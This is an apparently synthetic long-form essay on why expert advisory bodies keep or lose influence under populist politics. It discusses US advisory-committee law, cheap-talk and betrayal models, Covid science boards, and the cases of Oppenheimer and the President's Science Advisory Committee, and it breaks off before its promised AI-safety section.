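# How expert advisory bodies keep or lose influence under populist politics, and what this means for AI safety advisers

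## What advisory bodies do and what populists hold against them

An advisory body is a standing group of experts that gives a government findings or recommendations but cannot itself decide policy. Few ministers have any training in virology, reactor design or flood modelling, so they ask experts when a decision depends on such subjects. Capano, Howlett and colleagues (2023) note in *Dealing with the challenges of legitimacy, values, and politics in policy advice* that even isolated dictators take some advice, though often only to hear that they are right. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for members of Congress by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), counts 1,021 federal advisory committees in the United States in the 2023 fiscal year, including 264 in the health department and three in the housing department.

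### The main types

Advisory bodies differ mainly in whom they serve and who can close them. Some serve a president or a minister directly. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for example, exists under an executive order, which a president can issue or withdraw alone. The council lapses unless a president renews it. A September 2023 order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), extended the council and 36 other committees for two more years.

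Legislatures have their own advisory offices. The US Congressional Research Service, where Stuessy and Marchsteiner work, answers questions from members of Congress of any party and depends on Congress for its budget.

A statutory committee is one that a law passed by the legislature creates or requires. Laws required 58 percent of American committees in 2023, and some of these laws specify who must be on the committee. The health secretary chooses the nine members of the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, but Congress requires three health professionals, three members of the general public and three attorneys. At least two of the members of the public must be legal representatives of children who suffered a vaccine-related injury or death.

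Government testing institutes work more like laboratories than committees. Their staff run measurements and experiments and report the results, as the US Commerce Department's AI testing center (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) does with AI models. An international panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assesses research for many governments. No single government can close it, though any can stop funding it or ignore its reports.

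Governments follow much of this advice in routine business. American Action Forum's *Federal Advisory Committees*, an article from a US think tank, cites a study in which the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, sided with its committees in 88 percent of drug approval cases over ten years. But this agreement doesn't show how much the committees influenced the decisions, since the regulator's own scientists read the same trial data and might often have reached the same verdict without them.

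### The populist objection

Many researchers use the political scientist Cas Mudde's definition of populism. In *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), he described it as an ideology that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. Populism has two opposites, elitism and pluralism. Elitism keeps the moral division but wants the elite to rule. Pluralism rejects the division and holds that society consists of many groups with legitimate interests, and that politics should seek compromises between them.

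*Populism in Europe* (Mudde 2021) explains that populists separate the people from the elite by their moral values rather than by wealth or office, which is how a man as rich as Silvio Berlusconi could lead a populist party in Italy. Populism is also a thin ideology with no view of its own on taxes or immigration, so populists borrow the rest of their programme from a fuller ideology, often socialism on the left and nativism on the right. Critics object that "populist" is merely a term of abuse for one's opponents. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser answer that a clear definition avoids this problem if it can distinguish populist politicians from others, and they think theirs can.

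The idea of a general will gives populists a reason to distrust scientists, though the definition of populism does not mention them. If the people are of one mind and nothing may stand above what they want, then a body that tells the government "you cannot do this" on grounds that no one voted for is suspect. Mudde's example is a supreme court. An expert committee is an easier target because it lacks a court's legal authority. The complaint also has a democratic basis. Mudde regards populism as a reaction to some four decades in which mainstream politicians told voters that there was no alternative, and an expert report is convenient support for that claim.

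*Who supports science-related populism?* (Mede, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) describes a form of populism in which the elite is academic. A science-related populist must hold all four of these beliefs: ordinary people are virtuous, and their common sense and experience are a source of true knowledge; academics are an immoral elite whose knowledge is useless and biased; the people should decide what scientists study and what gets funded; and the people should decide what counts as true. Someone who trusts their own judgment over a professor's but has no wish to direct research money may be anti-intellectual, but is not a science-related populist. Neither is someone who distrusts scientists but wants no part in their work. This strict definition is useful because many "populist attacks on science" would meet only one or two of the conditions.

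### Quarrels that only look populist

Ordinary party conflict leads to attacks on experts even without populism. Capano and colleagues observe that opponents of a government often attack the experts it relies on, because damaging the experts damages the government. An opposition party that dismisses the treasury's forecasts, wins the election and brings in its own economists is behaving like a normal party, as long as it accepts that its rivals had a right to govern and will have that right again.

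Leaders of every persuasion also get angry at advice that blocks a favourite project or embarrasses them in public, but that anger would pass if the advice changed. A populist's complaint is about who gets to judge, so more agreeable advice from the same professors would not fully answer it.

Experts also face reasoned criticism, and sometimes deserve it. They make errors, take money from firms whose products they assess, and present value judgments as facts. The last fault is perhaps the hardest to correct. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but deciding whether that is worth the lost schooling requires a value judgment. Capano and colleagues note that Marxists have always criticised a capitalist bias in expert knowledge, and that feminist and postcolonial critics have in recent years added charges of patriarchal bias and racism. Much of this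 criticism used to stay within universities and is now common on social media. Patel (2026), in *Science Advice in Challenging Settings*, a review of 17 mostly European documents, describes a Swiss study of science advice during crises. Critics there objected to the advisers' lack of independence, their conflicting roles and the opacity of the process, while demand for expert input grew. Patel concludes that populism does not amount to a blanket rejection of experts, although the review maps a small literature and does not grade its quality.

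In practice, these motives mix, and politicians borrow one another's language. When the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine committee (ACIP) in June 2025, he accused it of serving industry, a charge that a reasonable critic might also make. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what remedy the accuser would accept. A critic concerned about conflicts of interest should be satisfied if members disclose their industry payments, or if people with the same expertise and no such ties replace them.

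Mudde thinks populism is usually secondary to the ideology that a party combines it with. A populist government that closes a climate committee may therefore be doing so to serve its energy policy rather than because it is populist.

### Survival, seats and influence

People who say that an advisory body has "lost its influence" may mean that it was abolished, that its members lost their seats, or that its advice no longer changes what the government does. Only the last is a loss of influence in the proper sense. A body survives as long as it continues to exist, even if its members are replaced or its advice is ignored.

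Suppose a law sets up a Flood Council of nine hydrologists, and the council advises against building on a river plain where a new minister has promised houses. She cannot repeal the law, so she replaces the nine with builders and mayors, who recommend the houses, and she accepts their recommendation. A year later, before work starts, the river floods the plain. The minister quietly bans construction there, using the boundaries from the old council's last report. The council has survived throughout, and the hydrologists shaped the policy even after losing their seats. Although the builders and mayors stayed on the council and the minister took their advice, they had no influence, because she would have approved the houses without them.

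Counting closed committees would miss everything that happened here, and counting accepted recommendations would make the new council look like a success. A body's survival doesn't show that it still has influence either, since it can keep its name, members and meeting room after ministers have stopped listening. In some of the studies Patel reviews, advisers' standing depends heavily on personal trust between them and decision-makers, and their influence can fall quickly once that trust goes, whatever the quality of their advice.

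### What American law protects

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) sets the rules for outside committees that advise US federal agencies and the president. Congress passed it after a House inquiry found a need for common rules, and amid worry that special interests would dominate the committees. The Act generally covers only committees with at least one member who is not a federal employee, so it would not cover a testing institute staffed entirely by civil servants. Congress also exempted the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve by name.

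A committee needs a charter before it can meet. The charter states the committee's purpose, the official it reports to, its likely cost and how often it expects to meet. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. The public may attend meetings and inspect the committee's papers and minutes, unless the president or the agency head closes a session and gives written reasons that the law allows. The committee expires after two years unless the president or the agency renews it or a statute sets a different lifespan.

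The executive has considerable control over federal advisory committees. Under the U.S. Code, a committee may meet only when a designated federal official calls or approves the meeting. That official must attend, may adjourn the meeting, and approves the agenda for all but presidential committees. An agency can therefore keep a committee inactive by not calling meetings, unless a statute sets a minimum number, as some do.

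The balance rule is even weaker. In July 2026 a federal judge, John Cronan, rejected a claim that President Trump's Religious Liberty Commission was unbalanced. In the ruling, excerpted in *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging Religious Liberty Commission Isn't "Fairly Balanced"* (2026) on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he noted that FACA never defines fair balance and that courts disagree over whether they may review it at all. He thought judges should intervene only in extreme cases, and that this was not one even if the plaintiffs were right that nine voting members out of thirteen were like-minded. He also measured balance against the task the president had set, so whoever writes the task has a lot of influence over who belongs on the committee.

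Members' seats have even less protection. Under the regulation *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (eCFR, 2025), unless a statute or other founding document provides otherwise, members serve "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, who alone sets their terms. The regulation also requires agency heads to make sure that the appointing authority does not improperly influence a committee's advice, which is awkward when the agency head can dismiss the advisers.

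Whether an advisory body survives depends on who created it. Presidents can close committees created by presidential order, and they can tell agencies to close theirs. In 1993 Bill Clinton, who was not a populist, ordered agencies to end a third of the committees that they had discretion to end. Donald Trump, whom many scholars class as a populist, ordered them to end at least the same share in 2019. A wave of closures is therefore poor evidence of populism by itself. Neither order could close committees required by statute. But Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that a statutory committee cannot conduct business without an approved charter, so it can exist in law while doing nothing.

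The Act reserves every decision to the president or another federal official. The closest it comes to guaranteeing a reply is a rule for presidential committees. Within a year of a committee's public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what action they propose or why they will take none.

FACA has more force when officials take outside advice in secret. In January 2026 a federal court found that the Energy Department had broken the law with a working group of five climate change skeptics (Volcovici, Reuters, *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law*). Environmental groups had sued because the department convened the group without public meetings or notice. A November 2026 complaint by CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense*, makes similar charges about Project Meridian,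 a Pentagon panel on future weapons whose members include Elon Musk. Both suits concern how advice gets into government, so they offer little help to an established adviser who wants to stay there or be heard.

So an American adviser usually has a weak legal claim to a seat and no claim to have their advice followed. Technical credibility, a reputation for being competent and usually right, might make up for this. A leader who ignores an accurate flood warning is worse off when the flood comes, and so has a selfish reason to keep advisers who predict correctly. But an adviser can be known for being right without being seen as neutral or on the leader's side. Even an adviser whose competence nobody doubts may suffer from perceived bias, the listener's sense that the adviser has different aims. Capano and colleagues make the related argument that experts' superior knowledge never secures their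 position for good, and that they have to keep winning acceptance from politicians and the public.

Are advisers protected by being technically right and well qualified, or by something else, such as a statute, aims they share with the leader, or allies outside government who would make a dismissal politically damaging? Studying only the advisers who kept their posts cannot answer this, because many of them may have been both able and agreeable to the leader. Cases where equally able advisers met different fates, or where a leader dismissed someone whom events then proved right, are more informative.

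## Theories of why leaders heed or discard expert advisers

A leader can be sure that an adviser knows the answer and still have good reason to ignore her if he thinks their goals differ. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled how much information advice can convey when goals differ in this way. Their model is a useful starting point because the expert in it never makes a mistake, so incompetence cannot explain why advice fails. Other scholars have focused on voters' fear of betrayal, the nature of scientific advice, politicians' need for someone to blame, and the reputations that public bodies build.

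### An expert with different aims

Suppose a river will rise to between 0 and 1 metre above its bank, with every height equally likely. A hydrologist knows the exact height, while a minister knows only the range. He wants to build a wall exactly as high as the water, and his loss is the square of any difference between the two heights. The hydrologist is more cautious and wants the wall to exceed the water by a fixed amount b, her bias, which the minister knows. She sends him a message that costs her nothing and that he cannot check, which economists call cheap talk, and then he builds the wall.

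If b is 0.1 and the minister believes every number he hears, the hydrologist will report 0.5 when the truth is 0.4. But he will expect this and subtract 0.1, so she will add more, and soon he will learn nothing from exact figures. Vaguer messages can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the expert in effect divides the range of possible values into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth.

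With a bias of 0.1, the hydrologist can report "low" for anything under 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The minister then builds a wall of 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. If the water will reach exactly 0.3, the hydrologist wants a wall of 0.4, which is equally far from both. At any lower level she prefers the low wall, because the high one would miss what she wants by more, so she has no reason to lie.

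The same reasoning applies to longer lists of messages. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. If N intervals fill the whole range, the lowest has length (1 − 2bN(N−1))/N, which is above zero only when 2N(N−1)b < 1. The largest N that satisfies this condition is the greatest number of distinct messages that the minister can believe. At b = 0.1, 2N(N−1)b is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the minister can believe at most two.

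| Bias b | Most messages | Where the intervals divide | Walls the minister builds | His average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 1 | nowhere | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25 the hydrologist conveys nothing, and the minister does no better than he would without an adviser. A better gauge or a more distinguished career would not help, because she already knows the exact height in every row. She is worse off too. Her average loss is the minister's plus b², by a formula in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024). At a bias of 0.1 her loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if she could commit to reporting the exact height and he believed her.

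Competence can even make the advice worse. The minister could replace the hydrologist with a colleague who shares her bias of 0.1 but can tell only whether the water will end up above or below 0.5. If it will stay below, the colleague's ideal wall is on average 0.35. The colleague then tells the truth, because an honest report produces a wall of 0.25, which is closer to that ideal than the 0.75 a false report would produce. The minister's error falls from 0.031 to 0.021, because someone who cannot see small differences cannot exaggerate by a small amount. Jain and Roy credit Fischer and Stocken with showing in 2001 that communication can be best when the expert's knowledge is imperfect. A loyalist with no bias and equally crude knowledge would also bring the error down to 0.021, so it would be sensible for the minister to replace the perfectly informed hydrologist with that loyalist.

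An expert's knowledge has value when the leader is already inclined to listen. In a version of the model in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders* (Szalay, 2012), the better informed the expert is, the more their advice changes the listener's decisions.

In the model, the expert's bias is real and both sides know its size. A leader who wrongly attributes a bias of 0.25 to an honest expert has the same reason to ignore her, and she may find it hard to change his mind. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) describes a dilemma in which citizens take consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of ignorance. The dilemma also appeared in the paper's experiments.

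The formula gives an upper limit on what a leader can believe, and he may believe less. Wolitzky points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the leader expects nothing useful from the expert, who therefore has no reason to give good advice, even if their aims are identical. But participants in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts, as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Truthful AI Advisors*.

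Much of this also depends on the minister being unable to check what he hears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) contrasts cheap talk with an approach begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which experts can withhold evidence but cannot lie. If the hydrologist has proof of the height and the minister knows she has it, he can treat silence as a sign that the river will not rise at all. She then prefers to show the proof whatever the height, so her bias no longer matters. Most real advice lies between these extremes. Another laboratory can repeat a vaccine trial, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to act on it. When events soon reveal the truth, a good record is evidence of honesty as well as skill. This is the main way technical credibility might reduce perceived bias.

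The minister can also do better by giving up some of his freedom and committing in advance to build whatever the hydrologist asks for, up to a limit of 0.9. With a bias of 0.1, she asks for slightly too much, but he benefits from everything she knows, and his average squared error drops to 0.009. A statute that ties consequences to an advisory body's findings works similarly, but it also takes a decision away from an elected official, which populists object to.

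An adviser whom the leader distrusts may still be credible on some questions. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the customer to buy either one. The customer wouldn't believe praise of both goods but can believe a statement about which is better. In Wolitzky's example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a minister who thinks a hydrologist always wants more spending can still trust her on which of two rivers is more likely to flood.

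Crawford and Sobel's model explains why leaders ignore advice better than it explains why they shut down advisory committees. In the model, a minister who can disregard a report loses nothing by receiving it, so he has no reason to dismiss the adviser who wrote it. A theory of dismissals has to include some way that keeping the adviser harms the minister.

### Competence as a danger

Di Tella and Rotemberg (2016), in *Populism and the Return of the "Paranoid Style"*, built a model in which a more competent leader can leave voters worse off. Voters choose a leader, who finds a solution to one of their problems with probability s, which is higher for more competent leaders. A solution can raise each voter's income from L to H, but a leader who finds one also gets the chance to help personal friends instead, and takes it with probability q. Voters are then left with L, as they would be if the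 leader had found no solution, but they also suffer a psychological loss B from the betrayal.

A voter's expected wellbeing is therefore L + s(1−q)(H−L) − sqB. Competence multiplies both the expected gain and the expected loss from betrayal, so voters are better off with a less competent leader whenever B/(H−L) > (1−q)/q. If a solution is worth £100 to a voter and leaders betray voters half the time, the voter should prefer a less competent leader if a betrayal would cost them more than £100. If leaders betray voters one time in five, the threshold rises to £400. Every leader in the model has the same q, so voters prefer incompetence because it gives a leader fewer opportunities to betray them, not because they see it as a sign of honesty.

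Di Tella and Rotemberg cite some independent evidence that betrayal hurts in this way. In a 2003 study by Koehler and Gershoff, people chose inferior safety products over better ones that carried a tiny risk of betrayal, but preferred the better ones when an equal risk had nothing to do with betrayal.

Their own test is weaker. Days before the 2016 US presidential election, they surveyed 4,078 people online in states where Donald Trump was polling relatively well. Half first read three statements about the value of competence in government. The statements had no average effect on voting intentions, but they raised support for Trump, whom respondents rated as less competent than Hillary Clinton, by 5 to 7 percentage points among rural people and among less educated white people in towns and suburbs, and lowered it among the rest. The statements gave a top university and a seat on a corporate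 board as sources of competence, so some respondents may have been reacting against universities and boardrooms rather than against competence itself.

The model is about elected leaders, so applying it to advisers takes an extra step. A president who suspects that government scientists serve his opponents might prefer scientists who are too weak to harm him. Di Tella and Rotemberg mention a closer model, published by Egorov and Sonin in 2011, in which able subordinates have more to gain from betraying their superior, who may therefore choose less able subordinates.

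*Drain the Swamp* (Gratton and Lee, 2023) offers a rival account, in which experience is a benefit that voters may decide to give up. Experienced public servants are better at delivering services and detecting emergencies, but they do not always want the same policies as voters, who may therefore demand novices. Proof of competence should help an adviser under attack if Gratton and Lee are right, but it could hurt her among people who expect betrayal if Di Tella and Rotemberg are right.

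### Useful or neutral

These economists assume that experts may have aims of their own. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2021) offers a reason why even advisers with no agenda come to look biased. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, Pamuk argues that governments expect committees to be both neutral and useful, and that these demands conflict. Advisers are supposed to refrain from moral and political judgments while also helping a government set its goals and reach them.

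Pamuk argues that advisory committees make value judgments in their ordinary work. Evidence is never complete, so advisers must decide when there is enough to act on, and that depends on which mistake would be worse. When they call a change "damage" or a "risk", they are also judging it to be bad. When they write a summary, they leave out whatever they think is unimportant. Advisers can try to avoid these judgments by claiming only what is beyond reasonable doubt, but they may then leave out an unlikely catastrophe that the decision maker needed to know about. Politicians may also ignore a report that doesn't address their concerns.

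Early in the Covid pandemic, American health officials did not know whether public mask-wearing would slow the virus, and they feared that hospitals would run short of masks. They told people that masks were ineffective and asked them not to buy any. Pamuk objects that the officials weighed one kind of error against another on the public's behalf without telling anyone. When they reversed their advice in April 2020, many people did not follow it, though Trump's insistence that masks were voluntary made this worse.

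The federal vaccine committee, ACIP, faced the same difficulty more openly. It provisionally put essential workers ahead of older people for Covid vaccines, partly because those workers were more likely to belong to the minorities hit hardest by the pandemic. The health agency's data implied that this plan would lead to thousands of extra deaths, a difference the committee called "minimal". After public criticism, it moved people over 75 up the list. Expertise in vaccines could not resolve how to weigh those deaths against fairness between groups.

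If Pamuk is right, technical credibility protects an advisory body only while the body avoids the judgments that make its advice useful. Committees that issue recommendations, such as vaccine committees, should attract more political attacks than bodies that mainly assess evidence, such as the US National Academies. But the National Academies should find it harder to change what a government does.

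Pamuk proposes that committees publish dissenting opinions, as the US Supreme Court does, so that outsiders can see which judgments were open to dispute. She cites the 1976 swine flu scare as a warning about unanimity. The director of the federal disease agency phoned ACIP's members and got their agreement to vaccinate the whole population, although several later admitted they had thought a pandemic unlikely. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million Americans received a vaccine that raised the risk of a rare nerve disease.

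The obvious objection to Pamuk's remedy is that politicians will pick whichever opinion suits them. Pamuk replies that this assumes the worst of politicians and the best of scientists, though she admits that there is little evidence either way. Her remedy seems best suited to governments that want to learn, because a leader who has already decided to discard the majority's advice could cite a signed scientific dissent to justify doing so.

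### Boards made to order

Governments also use advisers to protect themselves from blame. *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid-19* (Freedman, 2020) notes that following expert advice gives ministers some cover when things go wrong. *Bespoke scapegoats* (Koppl, Pronin and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain why so many governments created new scientific boards for Covid when they already had public health agencies.

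Their argument begins with the finding that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. In a long national crisis, they cannot easily pass the blame to local government. They can blame experts, but deferring to experts limits what a government can do, and experts can publicly blame the government in return. A board that the government creates for the crisis reduces both problems. It is small and visible, so blame stays with it. Ministers choose its members and can dissolve it. Because the members are scientists, ministers can also present their advice as something any responsible government must obey.

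The journal version of the article, *Bespoke science* (2025), has a different emphasis. It mainly argues that governments form such boards to control the advice they receive, and that shifting blame is one use of this control. A government can pick like-minded members, or it can let in a wider range of people and restrict them to minor questions. In Italy, a committee of mostly epidemiologists and other medical specialists shaped national decrees, while a separate committee on the economy and society had no direct effect on them.

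In Poland, 13 of the 17 members of the prime minister's Medical Council resigned in January 2022 because the government was ignoring their recommendations. A week later the prime minister abolished the council and appointed a new one with 29 members, including economists and representatives of institutions. Koppl and colleagues regard the new council as more compliant. It also had a wider range of expertise, which fits poorly with the idea that governments keep control by choosing narrow boards. Koppl and colleagues also count political agreement among members as narrowness, which makes the idea hard to refute.

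Sweden, the deviant case, appointed no ad hoc Covid board. Its government relied on the permanent Public Health Agency, whose state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the public face of the response. Koppl and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the governing coalition, which depended on a 73-point pact with two other parties. The pact, the January Agreement of 2019, included promises to help businesses. A narrow board might have driven away one of these partners, and nobody could have predicted what a broad one would recommend. The pact also left the government with little freedom of action, so a board would have had little to preserve. Overriding Tegnell would have been difficult as well, because the constitution forbids ministers to run agencies and because he was prominent enough to retaliate.

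This explanation is plausible, but Koppl and colleagues constructed it after the fact, and part of it works against their theory. They write that the Public Health Agency offered a convenient scapegoat if the Swedish strategy failed. If a permanent agency can take the blame, a government does not need a special board to do so. The constitution cannot be the whole explanation either, because Sweden did form a delegation of leading experts to advise the government on HIV, according to *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden* (Brusselaers, Steadson and colleagues, 2022). Brusselaers and colleagues, who are severe critics of Sweden's Covid strategy, accuse the agency of dismissing other scientists' advice as extreme. On their account, Sweden's arrangements protected only the agency's experts.

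Koppl and colleagues acknowledge that six case studies are a weak basis for claims about causes. Their theory is still distinctive in predicting that technical credibility gets advisers appointed but does not keep them in place. Politicians appoint scientists to borrow their prestige, but an adviser who wants to stay needs a way to blame the government if it blames them. Populist leaders may have less use for the prestige, because supporters who already think academics are corrupt will not be impressed that scientists approved a policy. Those supporters may, however, readily believe that scientists caused its failure.

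Freedman argues that welcome advice can be as dangerous as unwelcome advice because ministers don't challenge it, as happened in Britain with intelligence before the Iraq War and with scientific advice early in the pandemic.

### Reputation and the boundary around science

The Covid boards had little time to build a public following, but the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has studied organisations that had decades to do so. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration, he treats an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs held by many audiences, including legislators, drug companies, doctors, patients and journalists. These beliefs concern whether the agency gets results (performance), has decent aims and protects the people it should (morals), has the necessary skills and methods (technique), and follows proper rules (procedure). Technical credibility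 covers technique and part of performance, while perceived bias mostly concerns morals.

In the early 1960s one of the agency's medical officers, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which was causing severe birth defects in other countries. Her refusal showed scientific skill and also made the agency known to the public as a protector of children. Politicians who later attacked the agency had to take that reputation into account. Carpenter's theory implies that technical credibility protects a body when it matters to people whose support politicians need. Winning over one audience may alienate another, such as patients who want a new drug quickly and resent the caution that earned the agency its reputation. The theory also fits advisory committees less well than agencies, because a regulator deals with companies and patients every day, while few voters would notice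 if a committee that meets three times a year stopped meeting.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, studied advisory committees in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She drew on the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's idea of boundary work, the effort people put into drawing and defending a line between science and politics. Where that line falls determines whether experts or politicians settle a question. The hydrologist who wants an extra 0.1 metres on the wall can present that margin as science, although it reflects how much she dislikes floods. A minister can do the opposite and treat the height of the water as a matter of opinion.

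Jasanoff argues that a committee's authority depends on whether the people involved accept where it draws the line between science and policy. She found that the committees with the most political success left officials and advisers some room to negotiate where that line fell. Such negotiation requires both sides to agree that some questions belong to experts, which science-related populists reject because they hold that the people should decide what counts as true.

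### The rival predictions

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict will happen after events prove an adviser right. The table's entry for Di Tella and Rotemberg applies their model of elected leaders to advisers.

| Theory | What technical credibility does | What protects an adviser | After events prove the adviser right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and Sobel: biased advice | Adds value if perceived bias is small, and nothing if it is large | Aims close to the leader's, or claims that the leader can check | The leader still ignores her, unless he changes his view of her aims |
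| Di Tella and Rotemberg: fear of betrayal | Can count against her among people who expect betrayal | Trust in her loyalty, or too little skill to do harm | Suspicion may grow, since she has shown how able she is |
| Pamuk: usefulness against neutrality | Protects her while she avoids value judgments | Open debate and published dissent | Critics continue to dispute her values |
| Koppl and colleagues: boards made to order | Gets her appointed but does not keep her there | The means to blame the government in return | The leader keeps her only if it suits him |
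| Carpenter: reputation | Helps if audiences that politicians need care about it | Allies, and a good name for morals and procedure | Dismissing her becomes more costly |
| Jasanoff: boundary work | Helps on questions that both sides accept as scientific | A negotiated line between science and policy | She gains authority, unless the leader recasts the question as policy |

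## Case histories of American presidential advisers who lost their place, 1949–1973

Between 1949 and 1973, two committees of eminent American scientists gave presidents unwelcome advice. Many of the members had worked on the atomic bomb or wartime radar, and hardly anyone in Washington could credibly call them incompetent. Both committees lost their place anyway, which suggests that technical credibility alone does not protect advisers.

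### The hydrogen bomb

Congress created the General Advisory Committee in 1946 to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons. The committee's chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether the commission was doing enough for the country's defence, and in particular whether it should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee met over a weekend in October and heard from the State Department, the commission's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

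All eight members present advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They objected to this weapon in particular, since they also recommended making more material for atomic bombs. Their objection was largely moral. In the *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949), Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further and called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The committee also made the strategic argument that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with the atomic bombs it already had.

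The commissioners referred the question to President Truman. In their memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they described it as a problem the commission could not finally resolve. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. He had other advice and was entitled to weigh a moral and strategic judgment differently, so his decision does not show that he distrusted the committee. But the members had openly made a value judgment, and Pamuk says useful advisers cannot avoid making such judgments.

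Within ten days of Truman's decision, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed to have a list of communists in the State Department. Oppenheimer had communist friends and relatives in the 1930s. His term on the committee ended in 1952. In November 1953 William Borden, a former senior aide to the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance the next month. Its charges dealt mostly with his associations and false statements he had made to wartime security officers, but also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

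A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in private in the spring of 1954. According to Time's *The Atom*, the board certified his loyalty, but a majority found him "less than candid" and recommended against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one.

Even Oppenheimer's accusers did not dispute his ability. The decision of the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) quotes its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who said Oppenheimer had been "absolutely essential" during the war. Nichols thought his value had declined since then, because other scientists had become more skilled and because Oppenheimer had lost his objectivity. The first reason is duplicated expertise and the second is perceived bias. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, told the board he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood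 better and therefore trusted more. The expert in Crawford and Sobel's model faces the same problem, because a decision-maker can rely less on advice from an expert whose interests differ from their own.

It is hard to establish how far the 1949 advice caused Oppenheimer's fall. The commission's majority wrote that it had given no weight to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb, but many scientists did not believe this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) quotes newspaper columnists who found that scientists considered the charges irrelevant to a security proceeding. The timing supports the sceptics. The government had known about most of his associations when it put him in charge of Los Alamos, and the commission had cleared him again in 1947. After that, he gave unwelcome advice, and the country became much more afraid of communists.

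The committee continued to exist by statute after it lost the argument in 1950 and its chairman left in 1952, but it did not regain its influence. *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to a 1974 book on science advice, still lists it among the commission's main advisory bodies, but describes it as the government's most influential scientific committee only for the first several years after the war.

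Reassessments decades later only partly vindicated the committee and Oppenheimer. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a hydrogen bomb laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been basically correct, a judgment that depends partly on a guess about what the Soviet Union would have done if the Americans had held back. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary vacated the 1954 decision. The memo, quoted on a web page about the case, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, found failures "material to the fairness of the proceeding" but did not judge the merits.

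### Scientists in the White House

Eisenhower's administration took away Oppenheimer's clearance, but Eisenhower also gave scientists more access to the presidency than they had ever had in peacetime. A 42-member panel led by James Killian, the president of MIT, had impressed him in 1955 with a report on surprise attack. *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (Garwin, 2012) credits the panel's intelligence group with originating the U-2 spy plane. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower moved a little-known advisory group into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and made Killian his science adviser. The committee's 18 members met for two days a month. Their main job was to help the president check his own departments' proposals, which were sometimes self-serving.

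In *Presidential Science Advice*, a memo for President Ford's White House, Simmons (1975) calls the Eisenhower years the committee's honeymoon. Killian and his successor attended National Security Council meetings, and their prestige reassured a frightened public. They also agreed with Eisenhower about missiles and arms control. Koppl and colleagues would emphasise the scientists' prestige, while Crawford and Sobel would emphasise the aims they shared with the president. Eisenhower's scientists had both, so this period cannot show which mattered more.

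The committee's influence declined well before anyone tried to abolish it. Under Kennedy, a larger National Security Council staff took over much of its defence work. The committee expanded into pesticides, food and energy, where it foresaw several of the crises of the 1970s but had little effect on policy. Lyndon Johnson found his science adviser's memos too complicated and resented scientists' opposition to the Vietnam War. Garwin recalls that a White House official working on Vietnam did not know the committee existed, although it had three panels on the war and met in the same building.

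### Missile defence

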